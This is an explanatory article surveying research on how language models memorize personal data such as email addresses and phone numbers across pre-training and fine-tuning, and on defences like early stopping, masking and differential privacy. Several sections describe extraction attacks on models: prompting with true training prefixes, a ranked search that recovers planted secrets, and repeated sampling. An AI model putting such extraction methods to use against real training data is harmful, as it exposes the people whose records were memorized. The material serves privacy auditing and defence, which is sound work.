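# How Memorization of Personal Data Changes During Fine-Tuning and Later Training

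## Personal data, training stages and how memorization is tested

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. It may assign some passages from its training text such high probability that it can reproduce them word for word, which researchers call memorization. This is often harmless, as with a proverb or a standard licence text. It becomes a privacy problem when the passage contains personal data, also called personally identifiable information (PII), which is information that identifies a person, such as a name, an email address or a hospital record number.

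*SoK* (2023), a survey of memorization in general-purpose language models, distinguishes personal data that follows a fixed pattern, such as email addresses and phone numbers, from other kinds. Most experiments use data with a fixed pattern because a few lines of code can find every address in a model's output. However, a model that has learned the pattern can produce a correct address that was never in its training data, so a correct address does not prove memorization.

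### From pre-training to fine-tuning and beyond

Developers train a model in stages. Pre-training comes first and uses the most text, such as web pages, books and code, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). Supervised fine-tuning then continues the same kind of training on a much smaller set of chosen examples to fit the model to a task. Many developers then add preference training or reinforcement learning, which push the model towards answers that people or automatic checks score highly. Some also use distillation, in which a smaller model trains on the outputs of a larger one. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, review what researchers know about memorization at each stage. They found little work on reinforcement learning and no formal analysis of whether distillation passes memorized text from the larger model to the smaller one.

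The training sequence runs more than once. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training* (Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues, 2025) points out that companies keep updating their models with new data, and that people may ask a company to remove their data.

Each stage of training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights at one point in training. Engineers keep checkpoints so that they can resume a run after a crash, but researchers can also run the same memorization test on each one to see when a string became extractable and when it stopped being so. Borkar and colleagues saved a checkpoint after every 10% of a fine-tuning run and classified each string by its history across the checkpoints. This method misses anything that the model memorized and lost again between two checkpoints.

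Web text is full of addresses and phone numbers that somebody has already put online. Fine-tuning examples more often come from inside an organization, such as a hospital's patient records, a shop's support tickets or a company's mail, and the people in them had no reason to expect a wider audience. Removing names beforehand helps only partly. Borkar and colleagues note that filters miss some sensitive information, and that some tasks, such as those in health care, may need the personal details. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that some memorization helps a model deal with rare cases, but treats word-for-word retention of personal data as a separate matter and a serious privacy risk.

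Hospitals and companies seldom give such records to researchers, so much of the field uses one public substitute, the Enron email corpus. It consists of several hundred thousand emails between employees of Enron, an American energy company. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission released the emails while investigating the company. They were not written for publication, and *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) reports that many employees sent social security and credit card numbers in them.

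Enron emails are part of the pre-training data in some experiments and the fine-tuning data in others. The Pile, a public 825-gigabyte text collection, includes them, so models pre-trained on it (GPT-Neo, GPT-J and the Pythia family) have already been trained on the emails. Borkar and colleagues instead inserted email addresses from the Enron corpus into encyclopedia passages, each address exactly once, and fine-tuned models on the result, chiefly GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion weights). Before fine-tuning, they queried each model to make sure that it did not already produce those addresses.

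### How next-token training can reproduce a string

At every position in a training text, the model gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training then changes the weights slightly to make the token that did come next more probable in that context. It does this whether the token is a word that grammar requires or the next digit of somebody's phone number. The model can learn the grammatical word from thousands of other passages, but it can learn the digit only from the passage that contains the number. If the updates from that passage are large enough or repeated often enough, the model memorizes the number.

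The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. A string of ten tokens has a probability of about 0.35 if each token's probability is 0.9, but only about 0.001 if each is 0.5.

Carlini and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a network of about 600,000 weights, too small to store its training text word for word. They added a single sentence containing a social security number, 078-05-1120, to five megabytes of financial news. They trained the network until its error on unseen text was lowest, the point where a careful developer would stop. When given the sentence's opening words and the digits "078-", the network completed the number. In repeated runs, it needed the first two to four digits to do so.

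Repetition in the training data, larger models and longer prompts all tend to make a passage easier to extract. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) tested the GPT-Neo family on passages from its own training data. The share of passages extracted rose with the number of copies in the data. It also rose by about 19 percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size, and from 33% to 65% as the prompt grew from 50 to 450 tokens. These figures are averages over a sample that deliberately favoured repeated text, and individual passages can behave differently. *Sequence-Level Leakage Risk of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Tiwari and Suh, 2024) found that 30.4% to 41.5% of the passages it tested were easier to extract with a shorter prompt or from a smaller model.

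### Testing by prompting

Extraction means that a model outputs a string from its training data in response to a prompt. How much training data a researcher extracts depends heavily on which prompts they try.

One way to test for memorization is to give the model arbitrary prompts. Borkar and colleagues drew 25,000 snippets of ten tokens each from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and had the model continue each snippet for 256 tokens. They then searched the output for email addresses that also occurred in the fine-tuning data. This imitates an outsider who knows nothing about that data. The test can miss memorized addresses that other prompts might have revealed.

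To test for discoverable memorization, a tester prompts the model with the exact text that preceded the string in training. If the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789", the tester enters the first four words and checks whether the model produces the number. For longer passages, testers commonly use a 50-token prompt and require the output to match the next 50 tokens.

Tests with and without true training prefixes can give results that differ by many orders of magnitude. An early attack without them found about 600 memorized examples from GPT-2's 40 gigabytes of training text. With true prefixes, Carlini and colleagues showed that GPT-J had memorized at least 1% of the Pile. GPT-J is larger than GPT-2, but larger models memorize only two to five times as much as smaller ones in the same family, so most of the gap must come from the testing method. True prefixes suit a developer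 who is auditing a model and has its training data. They overstate how much a stranger could extract, though perhaps not how much a former colleague with half of an old email could.

### Exposure

Both of those tests end in yes or no. Exposure measures how far a model has gone towards memorizing a secret, including one that it does not yet output. Carlini and colleagues proposed it together with the canary, an artificial secret that the researcher plants in the training data, such as "The random number is" followed by nine random digits. After training, the researcher ranks all possible secrets of the same form by the probability the model gives them, likeliest first, and looks up the position of the planted one. Then

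exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the secret).

If a secret has one million possible values and the model ranks the true value first, exposure is log₂(1,000,000) − log₂(1) = 19.93 bits, the maximum for a secret of this size. If the model ranks the true value 1,000th, exposure is log₂(1,000,000) − log₂(1,000), or about 9.97 bits. Someone who guessed in the model's order would reach the secret on the 1,000th try, while blind guessing would take about 500,000 tries on average. Each further bit of exposure halves the number of guesses. A secret in the middle of the list has an exposure of 1, the typical score for a secret the model never trained on.

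A model may not generate a secret even when it ranks that secret first. In one run, the network ranked the planted number, 281265017, first among a billion candidates. But the most likely digit after the opening words was 0, so choosing the most likely continuation at every step would never have produced the number. Carlini and colleagues therefore wrote a search program that explores the most likely partial sequences first. It recovered such a number in about 100,000 queries instead of a billion.

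"The Secret Sharer" also applied its extraction program to secrets already present in the Enron emails, training a separate small network on the mail of each employee who had sent one. The program recovered three of the ten credit card and social security numbers. It recovered a social security number with an exposure of 32 bits but not a credit card number with 36 bits, because sixteen digits allow far more candidates than nine. Exposure scores are therefore comparable only between secrets of the same form. Measuring exposure also requires researchers to define every possible candidate, which is easy for digits but awkward for email addresses.

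### Counterfactual memorization

A model may give a record high probability because it trained on that record or because the record is easy to predict. To separate these causes, *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) defines counterfactual memorization as the average accuracy on a record among models trained with it, minus the average accuracy among models trained without it. Accuracy is the share of tokens for which the model's top prediction is correct.

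To estimate this for a whole dataset, they trained 400 models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. For any one document, about 100 models had trained on it and about 300 had not. An old news dispatch in capital letters scored 0.65. Notices about stock options, which a website produces from a template, scored about 0.04, because a model can learn nearly everything in one notice from the others.

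This measure comes closest to what people usually mean by memorizing a record, but it requires training hundreds of models, which few people have the resources to do. It also gives a low score to a home address that occurs in fifty documents, because removing one document changes little, even though the model may be able to reproduce the address exactly. Comparing a fine-tuned model with the same model before fine-tuning takes less computation, and Borkar and colleagues did this when they checked their starting models. This comparison can show that fine-tuning made the difference, but not that a particular record did, because fine-tuning also teaches the model how a company forms its email addresses.

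### One attempt or a thousand

Every prompting test needs a rule for turning the model's probabilities into text. Greedy decoding takes the most likely token at every step, so the same prompt always gives the same output. Sampling draws the next token at random in proportion to the probabilities, usually from only the k most likely tokens (top-k) or the most likely tokens up to a set share of the total probability (top-p). Researchers have mostly tested with greedy decoding, while commercial products commonly use sampling and let users ask again.

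Suppose that a model produces a certain address with probability p on each attempt. The probability that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the address appears at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.001, this is about 63% for 1,000 attempts and 95% for about 3,000. Greedy decoding may never produce the address, because it gives the same output on every attempt, and that output is wrong if another token outranks the right one at even a single position.

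*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) reports an example from the model Pythia 12B. Prompted with 50 tokens of a training passage, the model reproduced the next 36 under greedy decoding. The correct next token ranked second, so the output diverged from there. Under top-k sampling, the model produced the whole passage with a probability of 16.2%, or about once in six attempts. Feeding the true passage through the model once and multiplying the token probabilities gives this probability, p, without any sampling.

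Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of 10,000 Enron passages from Pythia 2.8B, while sampling with unlimited attempts could extract up to 9.04%. The choice of decoding method can also reverse a comparison between models. Greedy decoding extracted more from Pythia 1B than from GPT-Neo 1.3B, but sampling extracted less at every number of attempts that Hayes and colleagues tried. The same could happen between two checkpoints of one model. Under greedy decoding, a passage no longer counts as extracted if one of its tokens drops from most likely to second most likely, even if the probability of the whole passage has hardly changed.

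Assuming unlimited attempts, however, is generous to the attacker. With few attempts, sampling finds fewer passages than greedy decoding. On Pythia 2.8B, an attacker needed more than 17 attempts per passage before the number of passages with an even chance of being produced matched the greedy count. Tiwari and Suh, who assumed 30 attempts, estimated that single-attempt testing falls short by up to a factor of 2.14.

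Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* that "extractable" should describe only strings that a model will almost certainly output within a realistic number of queries. They estimated that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of the novel *The Da Vinci Code*, but that only 12.3% of the book would come out verbatim within 100,000 queries per passage. For personal data, a low probability of output still matters, because an attacker can often check a candidate phone or card number by other means and needs to be right only once.

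### Recall or guess

Suppose a model trained on many emails from one company is asked for John Smith's email address and answers with john.smith at the company's domain. The address is correct and appears in the training data, but the model may have assembled it from the name in the prompt and the company's usual format of first name, dot, last name. If so, it would do equally well for an employee whose address was not in the training data, and deleting John Smith's record from that data would not change the model's answer.

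Cooper and colleagues measured how often a model completes ordinary text exactly without having memorized it. They prompted OLMo 2 32B with passages from Wikipedia entries it had trained on, and with passages from entries written after its training data ended, which it could not have memorized. The model completed the next ten tokens exactly for 7.54% of the training passages. The false-positive rate, which they set from the later passages, was 1.84%, so about a quarter of the apparent memorization was due to predictable text. For 50 tokens, the two rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. The ten-token results are more relevant to email addresses, which are usually much closer to ten tokens long than to 50.

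They conclude that a claim of memorization needs control texts from the same kind of source and in the same format. Hayes and colleagues did run a control. They measured the share of passages that Pythia 2.8B had at least a 90% chance of producing within 500,000 attempts. The share was 4.4% for Enron passages from its training data and 0.3% for unseen emails. The gap is wide, but the unseen emails came from a 2007 collection for testing spam filters, which only loosely matches office mail.

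Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) carried out the most thorough study of this problem for personal data, *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*. They tested three multilingual models with 560 million, 1.3 billion and 13 billion weights. All three were trained on mC4, a public collection of web text, so the researchers could check what was in the training data. From mC4 they gathered nearly 49,000 records in 32 languages, each with a name, an email address and a phone number. They prompted the models with the 100 tokens before each address or number, decoded greedily, and counted a hit when the output contained the correct string.

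Their main measure is a score for how much of the answer already appears in the prompt. They ignore punctuation and capitals, split an address at the @ sign, and drop the ending, such as ".com". For each part, they find the longest run of characters that also appears in the prompt and calculate the share of the part it covers. They then average the two shares, weighted by length. If the prompt is "name: John Smith, email:" and the answer is john.smith@gmail.com, the prompt contains all nine letters of the name and, in the word "email", four of the five letters of "gmail". The score is therefore 13/14, or 0.93.

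| Model size | Target | Hits | Hit rate | Mean cue score, hits | Mean cue score, misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion | Email | 527 | 1.08% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 13 billion | Phone | 118 | 0.23% | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| 1.3 billion | Email | 364 | 0.75% | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| 1.3 billion | Phone | 91 | 0.19% | 0.84 | 0.18 |
| 560 million | Email | 111 | 0.23% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 560 million | Phone | 17 | 0.03% | 0.89 | 0.18 |

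Hits were rare and occurred mostly when the prompt contained most of the answer. When Luo and colleagues kept only email prompts with a cue score below 0.5, the hit rate fell almost to zero. In many of the phone hits, the prompt included a fax number that differed from the target by a digit or two. Among the few exceptions, the largest model completed one Belarusian email address that shared nothing with its prompt and one English phone number with a cue score of 0.20. These are better candidates for real recall than the hundreds of other hits.

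When the prompt held only a name, or a name and one other detail, the largest model recovered email addresses in 0.06% of cases and phone numbers in fewer than 0.01%. About four in five of the recovered addresses were Gmail accounts, mostly built from the owner's name. *SoK* uses a definition from earlier work, under which a model links two pieces of personal information if one makes the other more likely. But a name makes a name-based address more likely even if the model never trained on that person's data.

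The held-out test is the strongest evidence. Luo and colleagues collected 16,826 further records, removed every email address that also occurred in the training set, and repeated the measurement. At equal cue scores, the models succeeded about as often on these addresses as on the ones they had trained on. Recall should have made them more successful on the training addresses. The curves rest on only a few hundred hits, so they could miss a small advantage, but a small advantage cannot account for most of the hits.

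The researchers also prompted the models for lists of addresses without giving a name, and collected 20,000 outputs per language. The largest model produced 140 real addresses this way, none of which the other tests had recovered. Eight methods that use a model's confidence to infer whether a record was in its training data did little better than chance.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to fine-tuning. Luo and colleagues say they studied only pre-training, and a record may affect a model less when it is one among billions of web passages than when it is in a small fine-tuning set. Their filter also excludes every address that contains its owner's name, including any the model memorized, and greedy decoding misses strings that repeated sampling would produce. When they tested GPT-J on the Enron corpus, it completed 333 addresses, or 0.95%. The mean cue score was 0.77 for hits and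 0.55 for misses, a narrower gap than in the multilingual models, and they report no held-out test for Enron.

For a fine-tuned model, the corresponding control would be a set of email addresses from the same company that the developer kept out of the fine-tuning data. Prompting with random web snippets, as Borkar and colleagues do, keeps the person's name out of the prompt, but the model has still learned the address format and can guess a common name at a familiar domain. An address with an unusual middle initial or a number is better evidence of memorization because it is harder to guess.

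## How fine-tuning first memorizes personal data, and what limits it

Fine-tuning usually goes through the same examples several times, and each full pass is called an epoch. Developers track the validation loss, the model's average prediction error on examples kept out of training. This loss falls while the model learns patterns that also hold for new text, and rises when the model overfits, fitting its training examples so closely that it predicts new ones less well. Under early stopping, the developer keeps the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. Researchers have found a good deal of memorized text in this checkpoint, more than one would expect if memorization were simply a form of overfitting.

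### Memorization begins before overfitting

Mireshghallah, Uniyal and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization in NLP Fine-tuning Methods*, fine-tuned GPT-2 (124 million weights) for 20 epochs on Wikipedia articles, newspaper text and 7,180 Enron emails. After each epoch they ran a membership inference attack, which classified an example as training data if the fine-tuned model gave it a sufficiently higher probability than the original GPT-2 did. They set the threshold so that at most 10% of unseen examples would pass, and measured memorization as the share of training examples that passed. The attack can show that an example left a trace in the model, but not that anyone could extract the example.

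Researchers describe three phases of fine-tuning. In the first, memorization rises while the model gets better at predicting new text. In the second, validation results level off but memorization keeps rising. In the third, the model overfits. Earlier work on text classifiers had treated the second phase as one in which training could stop at any point. For privacy, the stopping point matters because each extra epoch in that phase adds memorization without improving validation results.

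The attack's success also depended on which weights the researchers trained. On Wikipedia text, at roughly similar validation results, it identified 19.2% of the training examples when they trained all the weights and 81.6% when they trained only the head, the last layer, which produces the token probabilities. With adapters, small modules inserted into a model whose other weights stay fixed, it identified 15% to 17%. The number of trained weights cannot explain the head's higher rate, since the head has 39 million weights and the full model has 124 million. Mireshghallah and colleagues suggest that the head's position at the output also matters.

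A second measure, exposure, ranked the methods less clearly. The researchers planted fifty copies of a sentence containing a six-digit number and calculated the number's exposure, which can be at most about 20 bits. Across the three datasets, exposure was 10.8 to 12.0 bits with head training and 1.3 to 7.0 bits with full training. It stayed below 5 bits with the smaller adapters, but with the larger ones it was higher than with head training on two of the three datasets. Among the adapters, only the smaller ones therefore look safer than head training on both measures.

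Those experiments used one small model. In *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorization for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (2025), Slack and Al Moubayed fine-tuned eight models with 1.4 to 70 billion weights for eight epochs on up to 5,000 examples. After every epoch, they prompted each model with 12, 16 or 20 tokens of a training example and checked whether greedy decoding produced the next 20. Memorization rose steeply in the first few epochs, often well before either validation loss or task accuracy reached its best value. Without countermeasures, Pythia 2.8B memorized 12.2% of its fine-tuning examples and Llama 3 70B memorized 25.7%. The examples were public texts such as news summaries and quiz questions, so these rates do not directly apply to phone numbers or email addresses.

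### A warning sign before verbatim memorization

An exact-match test counts only continuations that are entirely correct, so Slack and Al Moubayed also calculated a partial score from n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. They counted how many of the four-, five- and six-token runs in the true continuation appeared anywhere in the model's output. A 20-token continuation contains 48 such runs. If the model gets only the first ten tokens right, its output contains 18 of them, so it scores 37.5% but fails the exact-match test.

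In most datasets and epochs, passages that became extractable at the next epoch already scored well above those the model never memorized. The researchers used this pattern to create a stopping rule that ends training when the average score over the fine-tuning set exceeds 20%. Across the six models in their main comparison, the rule cut average memorization from 18.4% to 8.3%. Task performance ended 7.8% below the best result from unrestricted training.

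They then built the same idea into training by penalizing the fine-tuned model whenever it gave an n-gram much more probability than the pre-trained model did. This brought memorization down to 5.5% and the performance gap to 5.0%. They describe the improvement over the stopping rule as roughly 40%, though their averages give 34%.

The stopping rule can miss memorized personal data because it relies on an average over the whole fine-tuning set. Twenty memorized phone numbers would hardly change an average over 5,000 examples. Early stopping on validation loss has the same problem.

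### What makes a run memorize more

Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, looked at the sensitive strings themselves. They divide a fine-tuning set at random into two halves and train one model on each half with identical settings. For any token in the first half, they then calculate

advantage = log p(token, model trained on this half) − log p(token, model trained on the other half).

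Suppose the next token is a digit of somebody's phone number. If the model that trained on the number gives the digit a probability of 0.8 and the other model gives it 0.1, the advantage is log 8, or about 2.1. For a common word that both models predict with probability 0.8, the advantage is zero. The subtraction removes patterns found in both halves and leaves those found in only one. This method resembles counterfactual memorization but needs two models instead of hundreds.

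They ran the comparison on three kinds of data:

- Essays are real student essays in which annotators had marked names, email addresses, phone numbers and similar details. The model trains on every token.
- APEX consists of invented files on job applicants. The model learns to read an applicant's email address, phone number and postal address out of the file. For the memorization test, the researchers remove the file, so that a correct answer can come only from memory.
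- MedCase consists of published diagnostic cases, each with an invented patient identifier. The model learns to diagnose the case. The memorization test gives it the identifier alone and asks for the diagnosis.

The researchers scored the sensitive strings in four ways, including exposure and the advantage described above, and measured how well each score separated strings the model had trained on from strings it had not. The scale ran from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect separation). Most of the models in this part had between 70 million and 1 billion weights.

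Memorization grew until training had run for about ten times as many epochs as it took to reach the lowest validation loss, then levelled off. Early stopping therefore prevented much of it, but how much depended on the data. On APEX, where the training loss covered only the personal details, memorization stayed flat until validation loss reached its minimum and rose afterwards. On the essays, it rose from the start. Most of an essay is ordinary prose, so the prose determines when validation loss reaches its minimum, and the model starts memorizing the few phone numbers before then.

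A further experiment made this situation more extreme by mixing APEX examples with a few that required the model to give an applicant's favourite number, a random four-digit number that appeared nowhere in the file. When 20 of these examples were included in a 2,000-example set, the model memorized them far more strongly than when it trained on the 20 alone. Alone, they gave the model nothing general to learn, so validation loss was lowest after one epoch. In the mixture, the ordinary examples kept improving validation loss for several more epochs, and the model trained on the 20 numbers again in each one.

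Task difficulty also affected memorization. In another variant, the answer was a "portal number" calculated from details in the file by an unstated rule. The model learned the rule and memorized almost nothing when the rule was easy, but when it was too hard to learn, the model could lower its loss only by memorizing each applicant's number.

Models memorized each example more when the dataset was smaller or the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights) was higher. The learning rate still had an effect when the researchers compared runs that had reached the same training loss, so faster training alone does not explain it, and the researchers could not say what else caused it.

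Model size had no consistent effect at the early-stopped checkpoint. On the essays, the largest model memorized the most when all sizes shared one learning rate, and the least after the researchers lowered its learning rate. Slack and Al Moubayed found more verbatim memorization in larger models, but they tested a much wider range of sizes and used ordinary text. Any claim about the effect of model size should therefore include the learning rate and the stopping rule.

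### Penalizing what the other half cannot explain

Since the advantage can be calculated for every token during training, it can also become part of the training objective. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues first train a reference model on one half of the data and freeze it. They then train the model they intend to use on the other half, and for each token they minimize

−log p(token) + w × max(0, advantage − c).

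The first term is the ordinary next-token loss. The second is a penalty that applies only when a token's advantage exceeds a threshold c, usually 0, so no one has to label sensitive tokens. Above the threshold, the penalty multiplies the token's usual effect on the weights by 1 − w. With w = 0.5 the model keeps learning the token at half strength, with w = 1 it stops, and with a larger w training pushes the token's probability back down.

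Keeping each token's advantage below the threshold also limits the advantage of whole strings. If every token in a string of length L has an advantage of at most c, the model assigns the string at most e^(Lc) times the probability that the reference assigns it. For ten tokens and c = 0.1, the limit is about 2.7 times. The penalty discourages larger advantages but does not guarantee that every token stays below the threshold.

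Slack and Al Moubayed's penalty uses the pre-trained model as its reference. Because that model has not learned the fine-tuning task, the penalty can also discourage useful learning. A reference trained on the other half of the data has learned the task without training on the same records.

The researchers compared the new penalty with more than a dozen other methods, including dropout, weight decay and gradient clipping, and judged each model by whichever of the four scores showed the most memorization. Most of the other methods barely changed memorization. The new penalty removed most of it and kept task performance close to that of ordinary fine-tuning. In a mixture with twenty favourite numbers, it brought memorization close to the level of an untrained model while raising the loss on unseen examples by only a few thousandths. The advantage held on models of up to 8 billion weights.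 On the essays, the best results came from combining the penalty with LoRA, an adapter that adds small trainable matrices to frozen weights.

The method trains the final model on only half of the data, although that model still did better than the alternatives trained on all of it. The researchers did not test an attacker who knows about the defence and adapts to it. The method also depends on each person's details appearing in only one half. If a phone number appears in both, both models can learn it, so the advantage shrinks and the penalty has little effect.

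### Personal data that appears only in the input

In many fine-tuning tasks, the personal data is incidental. For example, a model doesn't need patients' names to learn to write follow-up plans from hospital letters. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* examines this case with three tasks: classifying about 30,000 synthetic financial documents in seven languages, extracting facts from 2,553 German pathology reports, and writing the follow-up sections of 26,306 German discharge summaries from a Munich hospital. The researchers masked personal data in the follow-up sections, so names appeared in the inputs but not in the target outputs.

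The experiments mainly used Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned with LoRA and early stopping. The test prompted the model with the 50 tokens that preceded a name in the training data and checked whether the name appeared in the next 25 tokens it generated. An easier version added the name's first letter to the prompt. For the hospital data, close matches counted as well as exact ones.

On the financial documents, the share of names extracted rose only from 10.0% before fine-tuning to 11.3% after. On the discharge summaries, the standard test extracted one name before fine-tuning and one after. The table shows the results of the easier test on the discharge summaries for seven models, with greedy decoding.

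| Model | Names before fine-tuning (distinct) | Names after fine-tuning (distinct) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25 (15) | 91 (15) |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 15 (12) | 47 (19) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40 (22) | 57 (25) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83 (41) | 48 (29) |
| Gemma 3 1B | 16 (9) | 21 (12) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 38 (24) | 24 (15) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90 (44) | 70 (36) |

The total number of names rose for the models below 4 billion weights and fell for the larger ones. The largest rise, for Llama 3.2 1B, was partly luck, since repeating the run with four other random seeds gave between 29 and 36 names. The number of distinct names did not rise for that model. Making the LoRA matrices eight times larger left the total at 40 names but raised the number of distinct names from 17 to 23.

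The original models had presumably never trained on the hospital's private records, so their hits in the "before" column must be guesses based on common names and hints in the prompt. Fine-tuning can add real recall, but it also teaches the model a narrower style, which can remove lucky guesses. The count shows only the net effect, so the 8- and 12-billion-weight models may have memorized some records even though their counts fell.

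It also matters whether the training loss covered the input tokens. If it did, the model learned to predict every name in a patient's letter, and the result is ordinary next-token memorization. If the loss covered only the outputs, nothing in training directly rewarded the model for predicting a name. The study does not specify which, and names only the training tool, SFTTrainer. According to the documentation for Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the tool leaves input tokens out of the loss by default when the data consists of separate prompts and completions. With plain running text, it leaves out only padding. In an older version, users had to switch on training on outputs alone.

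The defaults therefore don't tell us whether the loss included the inputs unless we also know the data format and the software version. After fine-tuning, the model gave the names in the discharge summaries much higher probability than before, which suggests that the loss included the inputs. But training on German medical outputs could also make a model better at predicting German medical inputs. Until someone repeats the experiment with the inputs explicitly included in the loss and then explicitly excluded, it does not show that a model memorizes text it was never trained to predict.

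### How much repetition matters

The same study reports that a name's frequency in the training data is a poor predictor of memorization. For each name in the discharge summaries, the researchers plotted its frequency in the training data against its frequency in the model's outputs. A straight line fitted to the points had an R² of 0.237, so training frequency accounted for less than a quarter of the variation in output frequency. This result came from a single training run of one model.

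*Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Noor, Lyu and Jiang, November 2026) seems to show the opposite. The researchers planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers among 75,000 other fine-tuning examples. Each planted example was a passage that stopped just before the address or number, which was given as the answer. They included each one 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 times, trained four models for three epochs, and prompted them with the same passages. The table shows the share of addresses and numbers extracted by greedy decoding, averaged over three runs.

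| Model | 1 copy | 2 copies | 5 copies | 10 copies | 20 copies | 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0% | 0.2% | 16.4% | 64.4% | 94.7% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.8% | 9.1% | 46.9% | 88.1% | 94.0% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.1% | 7.7% | 61.7% |
| VaultGemma 1B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6.3% | 45.8% |

Each column used different secrets, so some groups might have been easier to memorize than others. To rule this out, Noor and colleagues retrained Gemma 2 2B on the same 50 secrets at five levels of repetition. Extraction rose from 0% at one copy to 36% at five, 90% at ten and 98% at fifty, so repetition clearly increases extraction in this setting.

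Both findings can hold because the audit varied only the number of copies, while frequent names in the hospital data also differ from rare ones in where they occur, what surrounds them and how easy they are to guess. For instance, names in document headers were among the most frequent strings, but the model memorized them only when the researchers raised the learning rate about tenfold. Such differences scatter the points around the line even if repetition strongly affects how well the model memorizes each name. An R² of 0.237 also corresponds to a moderate correlation of about 0.49.

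The studies also differ in how the data was repeated. In the audit, the same passage preceded the secret in all fifty copies, the model was trained to answer with the secret, and the test used that same passage. A doctor's name may occur in fifty letters with different words before it each time, so no single prompt matches all fifty. The hospital study also counted a name whenever it appeared in any output, even one for another person's record, so its count includes guesses. The audit's curves start near zero, climb steeply and then flatten out, so a straight line fits them badly.

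Neither study supports treating any number of copies as safe. Noor and colleagues also trained the same four models with settings chosen for each model based on its task performance. In those runs, they extracted 93.6% of the ten-copy secrets from Gemma 3 1B (compared with 1.1% in the table) and 29.8% of the secrets that occurred only once.

They also tested whether common privacy scores predicted which planted secrets would be extracted. For a randomly chosen pair of one extracted and one unextracted secret, the model's loss ranked the extracted one as more memorized 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and exposure did about equally well. A membership score that had separated training from unseen examples almost perfectly in some models did so only 54% of the time. The TRAP results rest on scores of this kind. Lower scores are good evidence of a weaker trace in the model, but they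 do not show how many phone numbers an attacker could still extract.

### Masking repeated addresses

If repetition drives extraction, a developer can reduce repetition before training. Joshi and Smith (2025), in *Randomized Masked Finetuning*, used 10,000 Enron emails containing 24,480 distinct addresses, the most frequent of which appeared 879 times. They kept the first occurrence of each address and replaced every later one with an invented address of the same form that preserved one randomly chosen part of the original. For example, kay.mann@enron.com might become bob.mann@yahoo.org. The model still learns what an email address looks like and where one belongs.

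They saved 30 checkpoints over three epochs and prompted each with 16,000 snippets of web text. The average share of addresses extracted across the checkpoints fell from 0.308% with ordinary fine-tuning to 0.049%, a cut of about 84% (Joshi and Smith give 80.81%). Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by 5.7%. Removing the email headers that contained repeated addresses was less effective, leaving extraction at 0.084% and raising perplexity by 23.9%.

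Some of this improvement may come from the model guessing fewer addresses correctly rather than memorizing fewer, because the masked data contains far fewer addresses in the company's format. Masking also doesn't protect a person whose address occurs only once, and the model still trains on the copy left unmasked in every epoch. Masking can replace only the data that the developer's filters find.

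### Differential privacy

Each of these methods reduces memorization by an amount that researchers can only measure afterwards. Differential privacy instead sets a limit in advance on how much one record can affect the model. Let D be a training set, let D′ be the same set without one record, and let M be the training procedure, which includes some randomness. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets in either order and every set S of possible resulting models,

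Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Including the record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger protection.

Suppose a record contains a random nine-digit number, and a model trained without the record would produce that number on a given attempt with a probability of one in a billion. With ε = 5 and δ = 0.00001, e^ε is about 148, so the probability after training with the record is at most 148 in a billion plus 0.00001, or roughly one in 100,000. The bound helps much less with strings that are easy to guess. If the model would produce an email address 1% of the time without the record, the formula gives a limit of 148%, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 100%.

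The usual training method is DP-SGD. For each example, it calculates the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the weight change for that example. It then clips the gradients, shortening any that exceed a fixed length, to limit how much one example can contribute. Before updating the weights, it combines the gradients and adds random noise to hide whether any one example contributed.

Clipping alone does not reliably prevent extraction. Noor and colleagues found that it cut the extraction rate for Llama 3.2 1B from 64.4% to 2.2% when secrets appeared ten times, but they still extracted every secret that appeared fifty times. For Gemma 3 1B, clipping raised the extraction rate at fifty copies from 61.7% to 83.3%. When they also added noise for ε = 5, they extracted no secrets from any of the four models at any level of repetition, either with greedy decoding or with ten random samples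 per secret.

### Why the guarantee survives later training

Suppose that a developer trains a model privately and then puts it through a further procedure F that does not reuse the record. F might be fine-tuning on other data, or preference training. Take any set T of possible final models, and let S contain all the intermediate models that F would turn into a member of T. The final model is in T exactly when the intermediate model is in S, so

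Pr[F(M(D)) ∈ T] = Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ = e^ε × Pr[F(M(D′)) ∈ T] + δ.

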